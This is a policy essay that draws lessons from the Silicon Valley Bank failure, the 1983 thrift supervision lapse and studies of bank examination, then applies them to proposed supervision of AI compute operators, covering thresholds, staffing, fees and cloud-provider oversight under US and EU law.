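The bank grew from just over $50 billion in assets at the start of 2018 to about $209 billion at the end of 2021. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) traces the growth to deposits from venture-backed technology and life-science companies, which raised huge sums during the pandemic. The bank served nearly half of all such companies in the country.

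At the end of 2022, 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry. The depositors were also likely to need their money at the same time, because they worked in the same few industries and relied on the same investors.

The bank put much of this money into Treasury bonds and government-backed mortgage bonds. The borrowers were almost certain to repay, but older bonds lose value when new ones pay more interest. According to Tarullo, the portfolio had an average duration of 6.2 years, so each percentage-point rise in interest rates cut its value by roughly 6%.

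Accounting rules let a bank keep bonds on its books at cost if it intends to hold them to maturity. In 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's unrealized losses on such bonds grew from $1.3 billion to $15.2 billion, almost as much as its $15.5 billion of equity. Its official capital ratios stayed well above the minimum.

The bank had exceeded its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 its managers responded by changing the risk model's assumptions about how long deposits would stay, which lowered the measured risk without changing the bonds the bank held. They also removed hedges against rising rates because they expected rates to fall again. When the bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests later that year, they made some of the tests' assumptions less severe. The bank had no chief risk officer for most of its last year.

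Meanwhile, venture funding had slowed and start-ups were spending their deposits. On March 8, 2023, the parent company announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion in capital. On the same day Silvergate, which served crypto companies, said it was closing down.

On March 9 Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew more than $40 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. The bank expected another $100 billion in withdrawals the next day. Wachovia lost about $10 billion in deposits over eight days in 2008. California's bank regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on March 10. By May the FDIC estimated the loss to its insurance fund at $16.1 billion.

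Signature Bank in New York failed two days later. Like Silicon Valley Bank, it had grown quickly on large uninsured deposits, many of them from crypto companies. The FDIC, which supervised it, blamed poor management and growth without adequate controls, according to the Baker City Herald's *Federal Reserve Takes the Blame for Silicon Valley Bank Failure* (2023). First Republic Bank failed on May 1. It had fewer uninsured deposits and less interest-rate risk than the other two, and Tarullo thinks it might have survived if they had not failed first.

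### Findings without consequences

Examiners had 31 open findings about Silicon Valley Bank's safety and soundness when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. But the grades they gave the bank did not reflect these problems until late.

In an examination that began in 2018, supervisors noted that the bank depended on venture capital and private equity firms that could withdraw their deposits at short notice. They issued a matter requiring attention but still rated the bank's liquidity 1, the best grade. The rating did not change until August 2022.

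The lighter tier made this mistake easier to make. Supervisors of regional banks did only limited liquidity reviews, and their standard measures suited ordinary banks. One measure, "core" deposits as a share of assets, excluded some large deposits that tend to move quickly but included Silicon Valley Bank's big uninsured accounts as stable. Examiners' scheduled hours at the bank also fell by more than 40% from 2017 to 2020.

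In early 2021 examiners found serious weaknesses in the bank's information technology and told its managers that an enforcement action was coming, but then dropped it. The Federal Reserve says staff thought policymakers would not pursue it at the time.

The large-bank team took over later that year. It soon found six basic weaknesses in how the bank managed liquidity, and examiners proposed a lower grade. But officials put off the new ratings for six months to gather more evidence, partly because the previous team had rated the bank well as a smaller firm only a few months earlier.

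Even the new team paid more attention to the bank's procedures than to its financial position. In July 2022 the bank failed the liquidity stress test it had just become legally required to pass. It called the shortfall "operational", and supervisors accepted that description even though the shortfall broke a regulation.

In June 2022, the Federal Reserve's surveillance staff named the bank's parent among the firms with the largest unrealized losses. Two months later, examiners wrote that the bank's large holdings of cash and safe bonds reduced some of the risks of its rapid growth. They were right that these assets carried little risk of default, but they badly misjudged the interest rate risk.

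In the August 2022 letter, examiners finally lowered the management and overall grades to 3, which still implied that failure was unlikely. In November they decided to lower the market-risk grade too, but they had not finalized the change when the bank collapsed. They had also spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, the draft of which is dated March 10, 2023.

These events give some support to both sides of the dispute over management grades. Examiners neglected an obvious financial danger while they reviewed committees and frameworks. But they also first rated the firm unsatisfactory on governance and management, while its capital and liquidity grades stayed satisfactory until it failed. Under the rating system for large groups that took effect in 2026, the parent company would have kept its "well managed" status despite its one bad grade, for governance, though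 the bank's own ratings of 3 would still have caused trouble.

### Weaker rules or poor judgment

The Federal Reserve's 2023 review is usually called the Barr report, after Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision. It blames the bank's managers first, then the examiners for being slow. It also blames the 2018 and 2019 changes and a softer supervisory culture under Barr's predecessor, Randal Quarles. Fed staff repeatedly told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before criticizing them.

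The report found no written policy behind this pressure and says its effect on the case is hard to judge. The staff may have been right, but they had an obvious reason to blame their former boss.

Critics put more weight on the examiners' mistakes. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, argued that supervision had come to resemble management consulting. He wanted examiners to focus on core financial risks rather than simply be tougher. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* names inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate increases, rather than the 2018 law, as a main cause of the failure. Higher rates did cause the losses, but every American bank faced them and very few failed.

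Michelle Bowman, who now holds Barr's old job, commissioned another review from the consulting firm Starling Trust Sciences. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* justifies the new review by saying that internal staff did the first one quickly and with a limited scope. In its initial findings, from September 2026, Starling blames risk aversion and scattered decision-making among supervisors, not deregulation or social media, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. *Regulatory risk aversion contributed to SVB failure* (2026) quotes Bowman as saying that supervisors "knew, or should have known" about the dangers a year before the collapse.

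Campbell (2026) explains in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that these findings add little new evidence so far because they assess three earlier government reviews. Their independence is also in doubt. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators pointed to Bowman's vote for the 2019 changes and Starling's apparent links with Quarles. Bowman is already using the review to help restructure the Federal Reserve's supervision, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*.

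The two accounts agree that supervisors acted too slowly, but disagree about why. Quarles's policies could have made the delays worse, but they can't have started them. A review after the 2008 crisis had already found that supervisors studied risk processes instead of the risks and that a culture of consensus delayed decisions, as the Federal Reserve acknowledged in 2023. The delays also continued after Quarles left the job in 2021.

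The threshold changes kept the bank in a tier with lighter rules for years while it grew, and examiners had no say in that.

### Why it could happen under any leadership

Tarullo accepts that lax leaders make supervision worse, but argues that it will sometimes fail even under leaders who want it to be strict.

Politics is part of his explanation. In normal times, almost nobody campaigns for banks to lend less. When the federal agencies proposed guidance in January 2006 to restrain risky lending on commercial property, members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed over the next several years, many with heavy losses on those loans.

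Examiners are also hard to monitor, even for their own superiors. Tarullo says examiners have occasionally ignored instructions they disagreed with and reported that they had carried them out. Even public information doesn't always help. Bank analysts knew about Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses but had no particular reason to press the Federal Reserve about them.

His most original point is that career incentives can discourage examiners from pursuing dangers their agency hasn't listed. Leaders who want strict supervision tell staff which dangers to look for, and over time these instructions become a checklist. Examiners who follow it are doing what the agency asked and have some protection if the bank later fails. An examiner who spends that time on an unlisted concern may annoy superiors, and if they reject the concern and the bank finds out, the bank may stop taking the examiner seriously.

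Tarullo has asked many supervisors whether the fear of a failure on their watch outweighs the pressure to follow their agency's priorities. They generally say that a failure is unlikely and far off, while the consequences of ignoring those priorities are immediate. The same incentives can make examiners fussy about small matters that the agency has prioritized, so they can annoy a well-run bank with paperwork and miss the danger at a badly run one.

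He is less persuaded that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of being hired, since banks usually want rigorous people. Examiners' ability may matter more. He doubts that the average examiner at a large bank has the expertise to find hidden risks that the rules don't cover.

This account explains why examiners wrote so many findings about process, which is easy to put on a checklist. But the account is hard to test, because a theory that predicts occasional failures under any leadership fits almost any failure. The conversations with supervisors are also only anecdotes, as Tarullo says himself.

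He also warns against drawing too much from these cases, which can't show how many banks examiners saved. Decisions that seemed reasonable at the time look foolish once people know the outcome. The surveillance list of June 2022, for example, named Silicon Valley Bank's parent as one of several firms with large losses, but an agency that treated every firm on it as close to failure would have been wrong about most of them. The official reviews also include only selected facts, may be written to protect particular offices, and contain little about the discussions in which examiners may have raised concerns and lost the argument.

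Politics would probably weaken supervision of compute operators in a similar way. AI developers want cheap computing power quickly, and few voters would notice a missed security check. Developers have more reason than insured depositors to want strict security, because someone could steal their models. They have less reason to want strict checks on how they use the chips.

### Chips, megawatts or training runs

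A compute law would also need tiers, because a supervisor can't put a full team inside every company that rents out AI chips. The threshold could depend on several things:

| Trigger | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, in H100-equivalents | Tracks how much computing the operator can do | Officials must keep rating new types of chip |
| Megawatts | Easy to meter and hard to hide | Newer chips do more with the same power, and ordinary data centers use power too |
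| Size of a customer's training run | Finds a worrying job at an operator of any size | A customer can split the job, or stop just short of the limit |
| Possession of a valuable model's weights | Addresses theft directly | The operator may not know what is in a customer's files |

Singapore's main threshold of 10 megawatts shows how much these measures can differ. A site of that size could run roughly 7,000 H100s, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and network. The threshold would also apply to a data center of that size that only stores photographs.

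A threshold based only on chip count would miss some large training runs. Executive Order 14110 used a threshold of 10^26 operations. An H100 might perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice, so 100,000 of them would reach that total in about 29 days, and 10,000 would need about 290 days. If close supervision began at 100,000 chips, a customer willing to wait could train the model at a much smaller company.

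The risk of theft is even less related to an operator's size, because a thief needs only one copy of a large model, and a few dozen chips can be enough to hold and run one.

The number of chips an operator has should probably determine how closely it is supervised, and other duties should depend on what it does with them. Even a small operator would have to report a very large training run, and would have to meet a security standard before storing the most valuable model weights. Bank law already bases some duties on activity. The pre-2019 liquidity rule, for example, applied to banks with a lot of foreign business even if they were below its size limit.

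The threshold would also need updating. At the end of 2025, 100,000 H100-equivalents was about 0.5% of the world's stock. If the stock tripled again over the next year, that share would fall below 0.2%. With a fixed threshold, the supervisor might soon have far more large operators than it could examine. But raising the threshold could repeat the mistake of 2018, when the bank threshold rose just as Silicon Valley Bank reached it. A published formula, such as a share of the estimated world stock, would be harder to lobby against than an occasional vote. Any company already under close supervision should stay under it until examiners have assessed what would change if it left.

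### A neocloud that crosses the line within a year

The four-quarter average would work badly for computing. Suppose a neocloud grows steadily and triples its capacity in a year. When its average reached the threshold, its actual capacity would already be about 44% above the threshold. Silicon Valley Bank received its first ratings as a large bank about fourteen months after its average reached the threshold. After the same delay, the neocloud would be at about five times the threshold if it kept growing at that rate.

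A company's computing capacity can also grow in jumps. If the threshold were 100,000 H100-equivalents and a company with 30,000 switched on another 100,000 in December, its four-quarter average would not pass the threshold until the end of the following June. The company could run at full capacity for six months before the stricter tier applied.

A bank can take in billions of dollars in deposits with little warning, but a data center needs buildings, power and chips, which companies usually order months ahead. The law could put a company in the higher tier when it signs contracts that would take it over the tier's threshold. If the neocloud in the example had ordered its chips in March, examiners would have had nine months to prepare, and the transition period would have come before the chips started running. If the company wasn't ready by December, it could switch on only the first 70,000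 new chips.

To improve the handover between examiners, the Federal Reserve OIG recommended involving large-bank supervisors earlier, perhaps through joint reviews with the regional team, and forming the dedicated team sooner. A compute supervisor should do both. It should also let a company's old rating expire when the company changes tier, so that the new examiners don't have to explain why they disagree with a rating from four months earlier. The agency would need some spare examiners to form new teams sooner, since Silicon Valley Bank's new team was still adding key members in August 2022.

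Fast growth alone should prompt a closer look, even at operators well below the threshold. Because the whole industry is growing quickly, the supervisor could look for operators that grow much faster than the rest or get most of their revenue from one customer. It should also check what is happening at the site. For example, a team could try to steal a dummy model file to test how secure the company is, since reading its security policy tells an examiner only about its process.

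### The burden on small clouds

A company that rents out 2,000 H100s at $2 an hour has at most about $35 million in annual revenue. Five compliance staff at $200,000 each would cost it $1 million a year, or about 3% of that revenue. The same expense would be negligible for a hyperscaler. If the rules made small clouds unprofitable, they would strengthen the few companies that already own most of the world's AI computing power.

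Small operators could therefore have only three duties: to identify their customers, record how much computing each one uses, and report serious break-ins. The supervisor could provide free software for the identity checks. An operator might also get lighter treatment if it set a technical limit on the size of any one customer's job. Officials would need to test that the limit worked and compare records across operators to find jobs that a customer had split between them.

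Small operators would not need examiners on site all year, but they should expect some visits. If there were 300 small operators and the supervisor chose 30 at random each year, each would be visited once every ten years on average. Random visits alone would be too infrequent, so the supervisor should also visit any operator whose records look odd, such as one that suddenly rents half of its chips to a new customer.

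## When examiners left: the 1983 move from Little Rock to Dallas

In 1983 hundreds of savings and loans, also called thrifts, lost most of their supervision by accident. Unlike the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, which had examiners until the day it closed, this case can show how a bank behaves when almost nobody is watching.

In 1983, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised thrifts under a board in Washington. The one in Little Rock, Arkansas, covered five states, including Texas. Texans had wanted the office in Dallas since the 1950s, and the Arkansas senator who had resisted the move died in 1977. The official reason for moving was that Dallas was easier to reach. The board ordered a quick move, the relocation packages were poor, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. Most of the 11 who stayed were clerical staff or junior assistants, which left two field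 supervisors for almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles.

Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* calls the move "capricious". Economists find it useful because the supervisors left for reasons unrelated to the thrifts' condition. Supervisors normally spend the most time on banks already in trouble, so simply comparing banks that get more and less supervision can make supervision look harmful. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) used the move to estimate the effects of supervision. Their earlier draft, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2018), gives detailed figures.

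The supervisors who resigned had judged the quality of thrifts' loans and managers. A separate group of federal examiners, who mostly checked the books against the rules, lost fewer people, but the move disrupted their work too. Examinations per thrift fell by 28%, and many lasted part of a day instead of several days. Scrutiny took about two years to return to normal. Throughout this period, the written rules were the same as in other districts.

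### What the thrifts did

Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered thrifts in the district with those elsewhere, before and after the move. If risky lending had risen by two percentage points elsewhere and six in the district, for example, they would attribute the extra four points to the loss of supervision. They counted commercial property loans, loans for land and construction, and investments in property subsidiaries as risky.

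| Measure | Change relative to thrifts elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Risky property investments, as a share of assets | Up 3.5 to 5 percentage points on average, and more than 7 by the end of 1985 |
| Total assets | Grew 15–21% more |
| Reported capital ratio | Up 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points |
| Core capital ratio | Down about 1 percentage point |

The thrifts had raised their reported capital with accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses. An official who saw only the reported capital ratio would have thought the thrifts were getting safer.

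In early 1986 the other eleven districts lent 250 staff for an intensive six-week round of examinations. The extra risk-taking stopped growing when the borrowed staff arrived, even though they knew little about these thrifts. Enforcement actions rose 76% from the previous year, and officials sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department.

Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lapse caused about 24 additional failures, costing the thrifts' insurance fund $5.4 billion. Supervisors were also slower to close failing thrifts. Among thrifts that eventually failed, those in the district had about three times the odds of having been below the minimum capital requirement a year earlier as those elsewhere.

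### How convincing the experiment is

Falling oil prices probably do not explain the rise in risky lending, although parts of the district depended on oil. Thrifts in Arkansas took on more risk than those in neighboring Missouri, which had a different supervisor, and neither state produced much oil. Texas thrifts, despite their reputation, did not increase their risky lending significantly more than others in the district. The most persuasive evidence comes from commercial banks of similar size and business, which shared the local economy but had other supervisors. Their risky lending did not rise in the same way.

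Still, the move was one event in one district. Congress had recently let thrifts into riskier businesses, and many had very little capital left to lose, so the temptation to take risks was unusually strong. The district also lost nearly all its supervisors, so the episode is a poor guide to what happens when an agency loses a tenth of its staff.

The estimate of 24 failures is rougher than the lending figures. Kandrac and Schlusche worked out how risky investments and weak capital related to failure at thrifts elsewhere, then applied that relationship to the district.

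### Extra attention and tougher grades

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) studies a less drastic difference in supervision. The boundaries of the twelve Federal Reserve districts date from 1913 and no longer match where the big banks are. At the end of 2014, the largest banking group in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St. Louis district had $26 billion and would have been a minor one in New York.

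Timesheets from 2006 to 2014 show that the largest banking groups in each district, usually about five, received more than twice the supervisory hours that their size, complexity and condition would predict. Hirtle and colleagues matched these groups with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts. Bad loans made up a 15–25% smaller share of lending at the more closely supervised groups, and their earnings were steadier. Their growth and profits were not significantly lower. However, a district's largest banks may be safer for other reasons, such as loyal customers, and the matching may not have accounted for all of them.

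In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) built a model to predict the Federal Reserve's ratings of 2,593 bank holding companies from financial data, market prices and earlier ratings. The model explained 70–80% of the variation in ratings. They then tested whether the unexplained variation was noise or reflected something examiners had learned.

When examiners gave a rating one grade worse than a model predicted, the company's assets were about 5.9% lower the next year than they would otherwise have been, and its capital ratios were slightly higher. A rating one grade too generous was followed by more bad loans. Examiners also departed further from the model when they worked on site or close to the bank, which suggests they learned things there that weren't in the data. But the lower ratings may not have caused all of the shrinkage, because a good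 examiner would have marked down companies in hidden trouble, which might have shrunk anyway.

Some of the variation came from the examiners. An examiner who had graded other companies a full grade more harshly than the model predicted tended to grade the next one about a quarter of a grade more harshly. Beyhaghi and colleagues describe examiners as lenient in good times and strict after crises. Their figures only partly fit this description, because the most lenient ratings came during the 2007–2009 crisis.

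All three groups of researchers worked for the Federal Reserve when they wrote these papers. Access to confidential records often requires this, but it gives outsiders a reason for some caution. Even so, the papers' designs have different weaknesses and their results agree, so supervision very probably makes banks take less risk.

The effect on lending is less settled. Hirtle and colleagues found no significant reduction, while Beyhaghi and colleagues found that harsh grades reduced lending. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026) summarizes research on failing banks in which earlier intervention saved the FDIC money but tightened credit. Tarullo adds that close supervision, even if it works better than light supervision, may still miss the dangers that bring down a large bank.

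None of these studies measures theft or misuse, so they support compute supervision only by analogy. But a compute supervisor could run a cleaner experiment than the one in Little Rock by choosing at random which operators get extra visits, then comparing how well all of them resist an attempt to steal a dummy model file.

### Fees instead of a yearly budget

Congress sets most federal agencies' budgets every year, and can cut them or attach conditions. The bank agencies raise their own money. The OCC charges banks fees based mainly on their assets, the FDIC uses insurance premiums, and the Federal Reserve relies mostly on interest from the bonds it owns. A yearly budget vote would give Congress a convenient chance to weaken bank supervision, especially in good times. Tarullo suggests that Congress can use self-funding to restrain itself from doing so.

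Funding examinations through fees gives limited protection against staff cuts. Thrifts paid fees toward their examinations in 1983, but the White House budget office still ordered staff cuts at the end of that year, and the system needed an exemption to recruit more examiners. Fees also don't stop an agency's own leaders from shrinking it.

### How many examiners there are

The five largest US banking groups had $2.3 trillion in assets in 1999. The five largest had $13.2 trillion in 2024, a little over three times as much after inflation. According to Tarullo, the number of OCC examiners rose by about 27% over the same period. The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by about half, from 2,448 in 2001 to around 3,700 in 2022.

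The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. Some of the growth came from mergers between banks that examiners already covered, and Goldman Sachs, now one of the five, was not a bank holding company in 1999. But the examiners' work also got harder, because large banks now do far more complicated trading.

The 30% cut that the Federal Reserve announced in October 2025 applies only to the supervision division in Washington, which was to shrink from 500 people to about 350 by the end of 2026, as Banking Dive reported. Most of the system's supervisors work at the twelve regional Reserve Banks, so the 150 jobs are about 4% of the system's 2022 total. The 500 figure was the division's authorized headcount, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025), so some of those jobs may already have been vacant.

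The effect could still be larger than 4%, because the Washington staff coordinate work across the regions. Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as vice chair for supervision, warned that the cuts would slow supervisors' response to risks and said the capacity had taken nearly a decade to build (Free Malaysia Today, *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount*, 2025). As of early December 2026, the Federal Reserve does not appear to have published how many people have left.

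### Staffing a compute supervisor

In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight most important banking groups. A compute supervisor could start with the same number for each of, say, twelve large operators: the five US hyperscalers, SpaceX and six leading neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius.

| Role | People | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated teams | 180–240 | 15 to 20 for each of 12 operators |
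| Security testers | 40 | Four teams of ten, enough to test every operator once a year |
| Chip and network specialists | 20 | Shared between the teams |
| Analysts of usage records | 20 | Looking for jobs that customers have split between operators |
| Visits to small operators | 10 | About 30 random visits a year, plus follow-up |
| Lawyers, managers and support | 60 | Roughly a fifth on top |
| **Total** | **330–390** | |

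The dedicated teams are the most uncertain part. Michael Hsu, who ran the OCC from 2021 to early 2025, writes in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that an examination can occupy up to a dozen people for six to twelve weeks. A team of 20 could do about six of the longest examinations a year if it did nothing else, but it would also have to do daily monitoring. If each hyperscaler had a team of 50 instead, the total would exceed 500.

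Bank supervision provides a rough guide to the cost. The three federal agencies spent or budgeted about $3.9 billion a year for supervision around 2019, according to figures in Beyhaghi and colleagues. Their conference slides put the number of bank examiners nationwide at more than 7,000, which may include state examiners. That works out to somewhat over $500,000 per examiner, including support staff and overheads. At $500,000 a person, the compute supervisor would cost $165 million to $195 million a year.

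Operators could easily afford this. The five hyperscalers owned about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so even if they paid the whole bill, it would come to less than $14 a year per H100-equivalent, or about seven hours' rent at $2 an hour. The fee formula should still keep the agency from depending too heavily on one company.

No existing agency has this capacity to spare:

- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, was allotted up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. At $500,000 each, that would pay for 20 people.
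- The Bureau of Industry and Security received about $235 million for the same year, and had roughly 500 to 600 employees before that increase. It has to cover export controls on everything from chips to aircraft parts.
- The UK AI Security Institute has had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It is the closest match in skills, but it mainly studies and tests AI models and has no power to supervise data centers.

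These figures date from 2025 and early 2026, and the three bodies may have grown since.

### Pay and training

An agency supervising compute operators would find it easier to fund salaries than to find qualified people. Before the 1983 move, the president of the Little Rock bank warned that supervisors' skills were "not routinely available in any job market". The following year, the share of trainees among the district's examiners was about twice the national average. A bank examiner typically needs around four years to qualify fully, and the compute agency would have no experienced staff to train its first recruits.

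The ordinary US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, well under what a senior security engineer can earn at a hyperscaler. The bank agencies have their own, higher scales, and a compute supervisor would need the same freedom to set pay. The UK institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but low for the industry. Better pay would not solve every staffing problem, since the FDIC can set its own salaries and still had trouble filling the team that supervised Signature Bank.

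A compute supervisor would at least need far fewer experts than the bank agencies do. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve created a more intensive program for the largest banking groups, with committees where supervisors could raise tentative concerns and get help from economists. Tarullo thinks extending it to thousands of banks would take more good people than the agencies could realistically hire. Staffing a similar program for twelve compute operators would be manageable. However, some participants told Tarullo that even the Federal Reserve's program had become rigid.

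### AI tools for examiners

Tarullo thinks AI may be the best remedy for both the shortage of expertise and the career pressures that discourage examiners from going beyond their checklists. His proposed system would read banks' financial reports, confidential examination files and outside analysts' work, and flag anything that looked dangerous. Examiners would have to investigate each warning and record what they decided, and their superiors would have to record whether they agreed.

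Unlike an examiner, a model has no career to protect. A written record would show who dismissed a warning, which may matter more than better detection, because a Federal Reserve model had already indicated a possible liquidity problem at Silicon Valley Bank and nobody appears to have followed up. An agency could keep such a record without any AI.

Tarullo admits that his idea is speculative, and he would begin by using AI alongside ordinary examinations. AI can now read far more paperwork than any team of examiners. The harder problems are that too many false alarms would overwhelm the staff and that banks might learn to write documents that don't trigger warnings. Hsu would automate checklist items and document checks, and save full examinations for the biggest risks.

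These tools should suit compute supervision well, because usage records are already digital. Software could search the records for split training jobs, and AI agents could help test the operators' defenses. The tools would also produce more leads for people to investigate, so the agency shouldn't cut its staffing plan in advance.

The supervisor would also have a conflict of interest that bank agencies mostly avoid. The strongest AI models come from companies that own the data centers being examined or rent space in them. If examiners used Google's model to look for faults at Google, they would need to check that it wasn't missing any. They could plant known faults in test records, run models from several developers on the same files, and keep the system on government machines.

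## Financial regulators already examine cloud companies

Bank regulators have already sent examiners to Amazon, so a compute supervisor would have a precedent for doing the same. They examine cloud companies because banks keep customer records and run payment software on rented machines. US regulators rely on a 1962 law. The European Union and the United Kingdom have newer laws, and each oversees a short list of technology companies that includes Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

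### The Bank Service Company Act

Congress passed the Bank Service Company Act when banks were starting to share computers for jobs such as sorting checks. The U.S. Code's *Regulation and examination of bank service companies* lets a bank's federal supervisor regulate and examine this kind of work when the bank hires another company to do it, as if the bank were doing it itself. The bank must report the arrangement within 30 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 12, §1867*, but the cloud company does not need anyone's permission to provide the service.

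The Act mostly names clerical services, such as posting deposits and mailing statements, but the agencies interpret it broadly. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) includes data storage companies among the providers the agencies examine.

The *Bank Service Company Act* gives the agencies much less power to punish cloud companies than to examine them. They can issue orders and fines against a "bank service company" as if it were an insured bank, but the Act's definition covers only companies that banks own, which excludes Amazon. An agency could try other routes, such as the Act's general power to issue orders, or a separate law on contractors who recklessly take part in a bank's unsafe practices. Amazon could challenge either in court.

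In 2013, after Hurricane Sandy, the agencies reached a formal agreement with Jack Henry, which processes transactions for small banks, over its disaster planning. Jack Henry consented, so no judge had to decide how far the agencies' power goes.

An agency's surest option is to act through the bank, which it can order to fix the problem or leave the provider. The threat of an order to leave is credible when the provider is a small processor, but a bank that has built its software around Amazon's services might need years to do so.

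### The 2019 visit to Amazon

In April 2019, examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond visited an Amazon facility in Virginia. *Fed hiring more staff to examine cloud providers* calls the visit the first formal examination of a cloud company and reports that the Federal Reserve was hiring people to do more examinations at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

The Federal Reserve examiners concentrated on Amazon's resilience and backup systems. An Amazon employee escorted them, and they could read certain documents on Amazon's laptops but could not take anything away, according to The Daily Beast's *Federal Reserve Examined Amazon Facility in Virginia*. The examiners later asked for more documents. Amazon wanted to know how the Federal Reserve would store and use them, who would see them and for how long, Banking Dive reported. It is not public whether Amazon handed them over. These accounts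 all rely on one Wall Street Journal article.

Amazon's questions seem more reasonable now that hackers have broken into the OCC's email. But the examiners at Amazon had much less freedom than a team that works inside a large bank all year.

Around the time of the visit, a former Amazon employee broke into data that Capital One kept in Amazon's cloud. The Richmond examiners, who also supervised Capital One, apparently knew nothing about the breach, according to American Banker's *Fed's examination of the cloud; lawmakers seek meeting with CapOne, Amazon*. The examiners had not necessarily done poor work, because the hacker got in through a firewall that Capital One had misconfigured, and a review of Amazon's backups would not have found that.

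In 2020 the OCC fined Capital One $80 million but did not fine Amazon. That outcome fits the technology companies' usual argument that they provide the system and the client has to secure it. The same division of responsibility would exist at a data center that rents chips to an AI developer, so examiners who inspected only the operator could miss the developer's mistakes.

In August 2019, Representatives Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez asked for closer federal supervision of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as systemically important companies. The council of regulators with the power to order this does not appear to have done so.

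### Grades for technology providers

American examiners grade technology providers on a scale that works much like CAMELS. The Federal Reserve describes four components:

| Component | What examiners judge |
|---|---|
| Audit | Whether independent reviewers test the systems and report problems |
| Management | How well directors and managers plan for and control technology risks |
| Development and acquisition | How carefully the provider builds, buys and changes its systems |
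| Support and delivery | Whether the services run reliably and securely |

The component and composite grades run from 1 to 5, according to the FFIEC's *Supervision of Technology Service Providers*. Under the *Uniform Rating System for Information Technology (URSIT)*, as published by the Kansas Office of the State Bank Commissioner, a provider with a composite of 1 performs strongly in every respect and generally has no component worse than 2.

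The grade affects how soon examiners return and how much work they do. But a poor grade hurts a provider less than a poor CAMELS grade hurts a bank, because the provider pays no deposit insurance premiums and does not need bank regulators' approval to buy another company. The provider's main commercial risk is that its bank customers will read the report.

The examination report goes to the cloud provider and the agencies. A bank can generally get a copy only if it already had a contract with the provider when the examination took place. A bank that is still choosing between Amazon and Google therefore can't use the reports to compare them. The public can't see the reports either, so outsiders don't know what grade Amazon has, or whether it has one.

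There is a gap in the oversight of credit unions' technology providers. The FFIEC notes that the federal regulator of credit unions has no authority of its own over these providers. The regulator therefore depends on the other agencies or on the provider's cooperation.

### How Europe picks its critical providers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 17, 2025. Its overseers are the three European Supervisory Authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets.

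Every European financial firm has to keep a register of its technology contracts. The authorities combine these registers and apply six numerical tests, then five that need more judgment. According to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Guide on oversight activities* (2025), the tests cover four things:

- how much damage a large failure at the provider would do to financial services
- how important its financial customers are
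- how far those customers rely on it for critical work
- how hard it would be to replace

A company that meets the tests has six weeks to respond before the authorities decide. A company left off the list can ask to join it for a fee of €50,000 (EIOPA's *DORA oversight*). Perhaps a smaller provider would do this to reassure banks.

On November 18, 2025, EU regulators named 19 critical technology providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, data-center operators and telecoms companies, as TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* describes. Oracle is also on the list, but Meta and CoreWeave are not, although both run huge numbers of AI chips. A company with a million chips would not qualify if no bank depended on it.

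### What European examiners can do

Each of the 19 providers has its own joint examination team, with staff from the three authorities and from national regulators. The team writes a yearly plan based on the provider's risks and shares it with the company. It then meets the company's managers regularly and reads documents such as security test reports and technology budgets.

If the team needs more information, it can open an investigation or an inspection. Inspectors can enter offices and data centers, examine systems and networks, and seal rooms or records while they work. They normally give notice, but can skip it in an emergency or if a warning would make the inspection ineffective. Outside the EU, they can inspect only if the company consents and the local authorities do not object.

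Suppose inspectors find that a cloud company's backup systems all depend on one site. They write a report and let the company check the facts. The authorities have three months from the end of the inspection to issue a recommendation. The deadline for carrying it out might be a few months for a simple fix and up to two years for a hard one. The company gets 30 days to show how the change would affect its other customers.

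However, the recommendation is not binding, and the company may refuse to follow it if it explains why. If the authorities find the explanation inadequate, they must publicly name the company and describe how it failed to comply. As a last resort, national regulators can make banks suspend or end their use of the service, which would be a drastic step if the provider were Amazon.

DORA imposes financial penalties mainly for obstructing examiners. A provider that withholds information or blocks an inspection can be fined up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses to comply, for at most six months. For a provider with a yearly turnover of $100 billion, the maximum would be about $2.7 million a day, or some $500 million in total. A provider that cooperated fully with examiners but then declined to fix its backups would not be fined.

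### The first year

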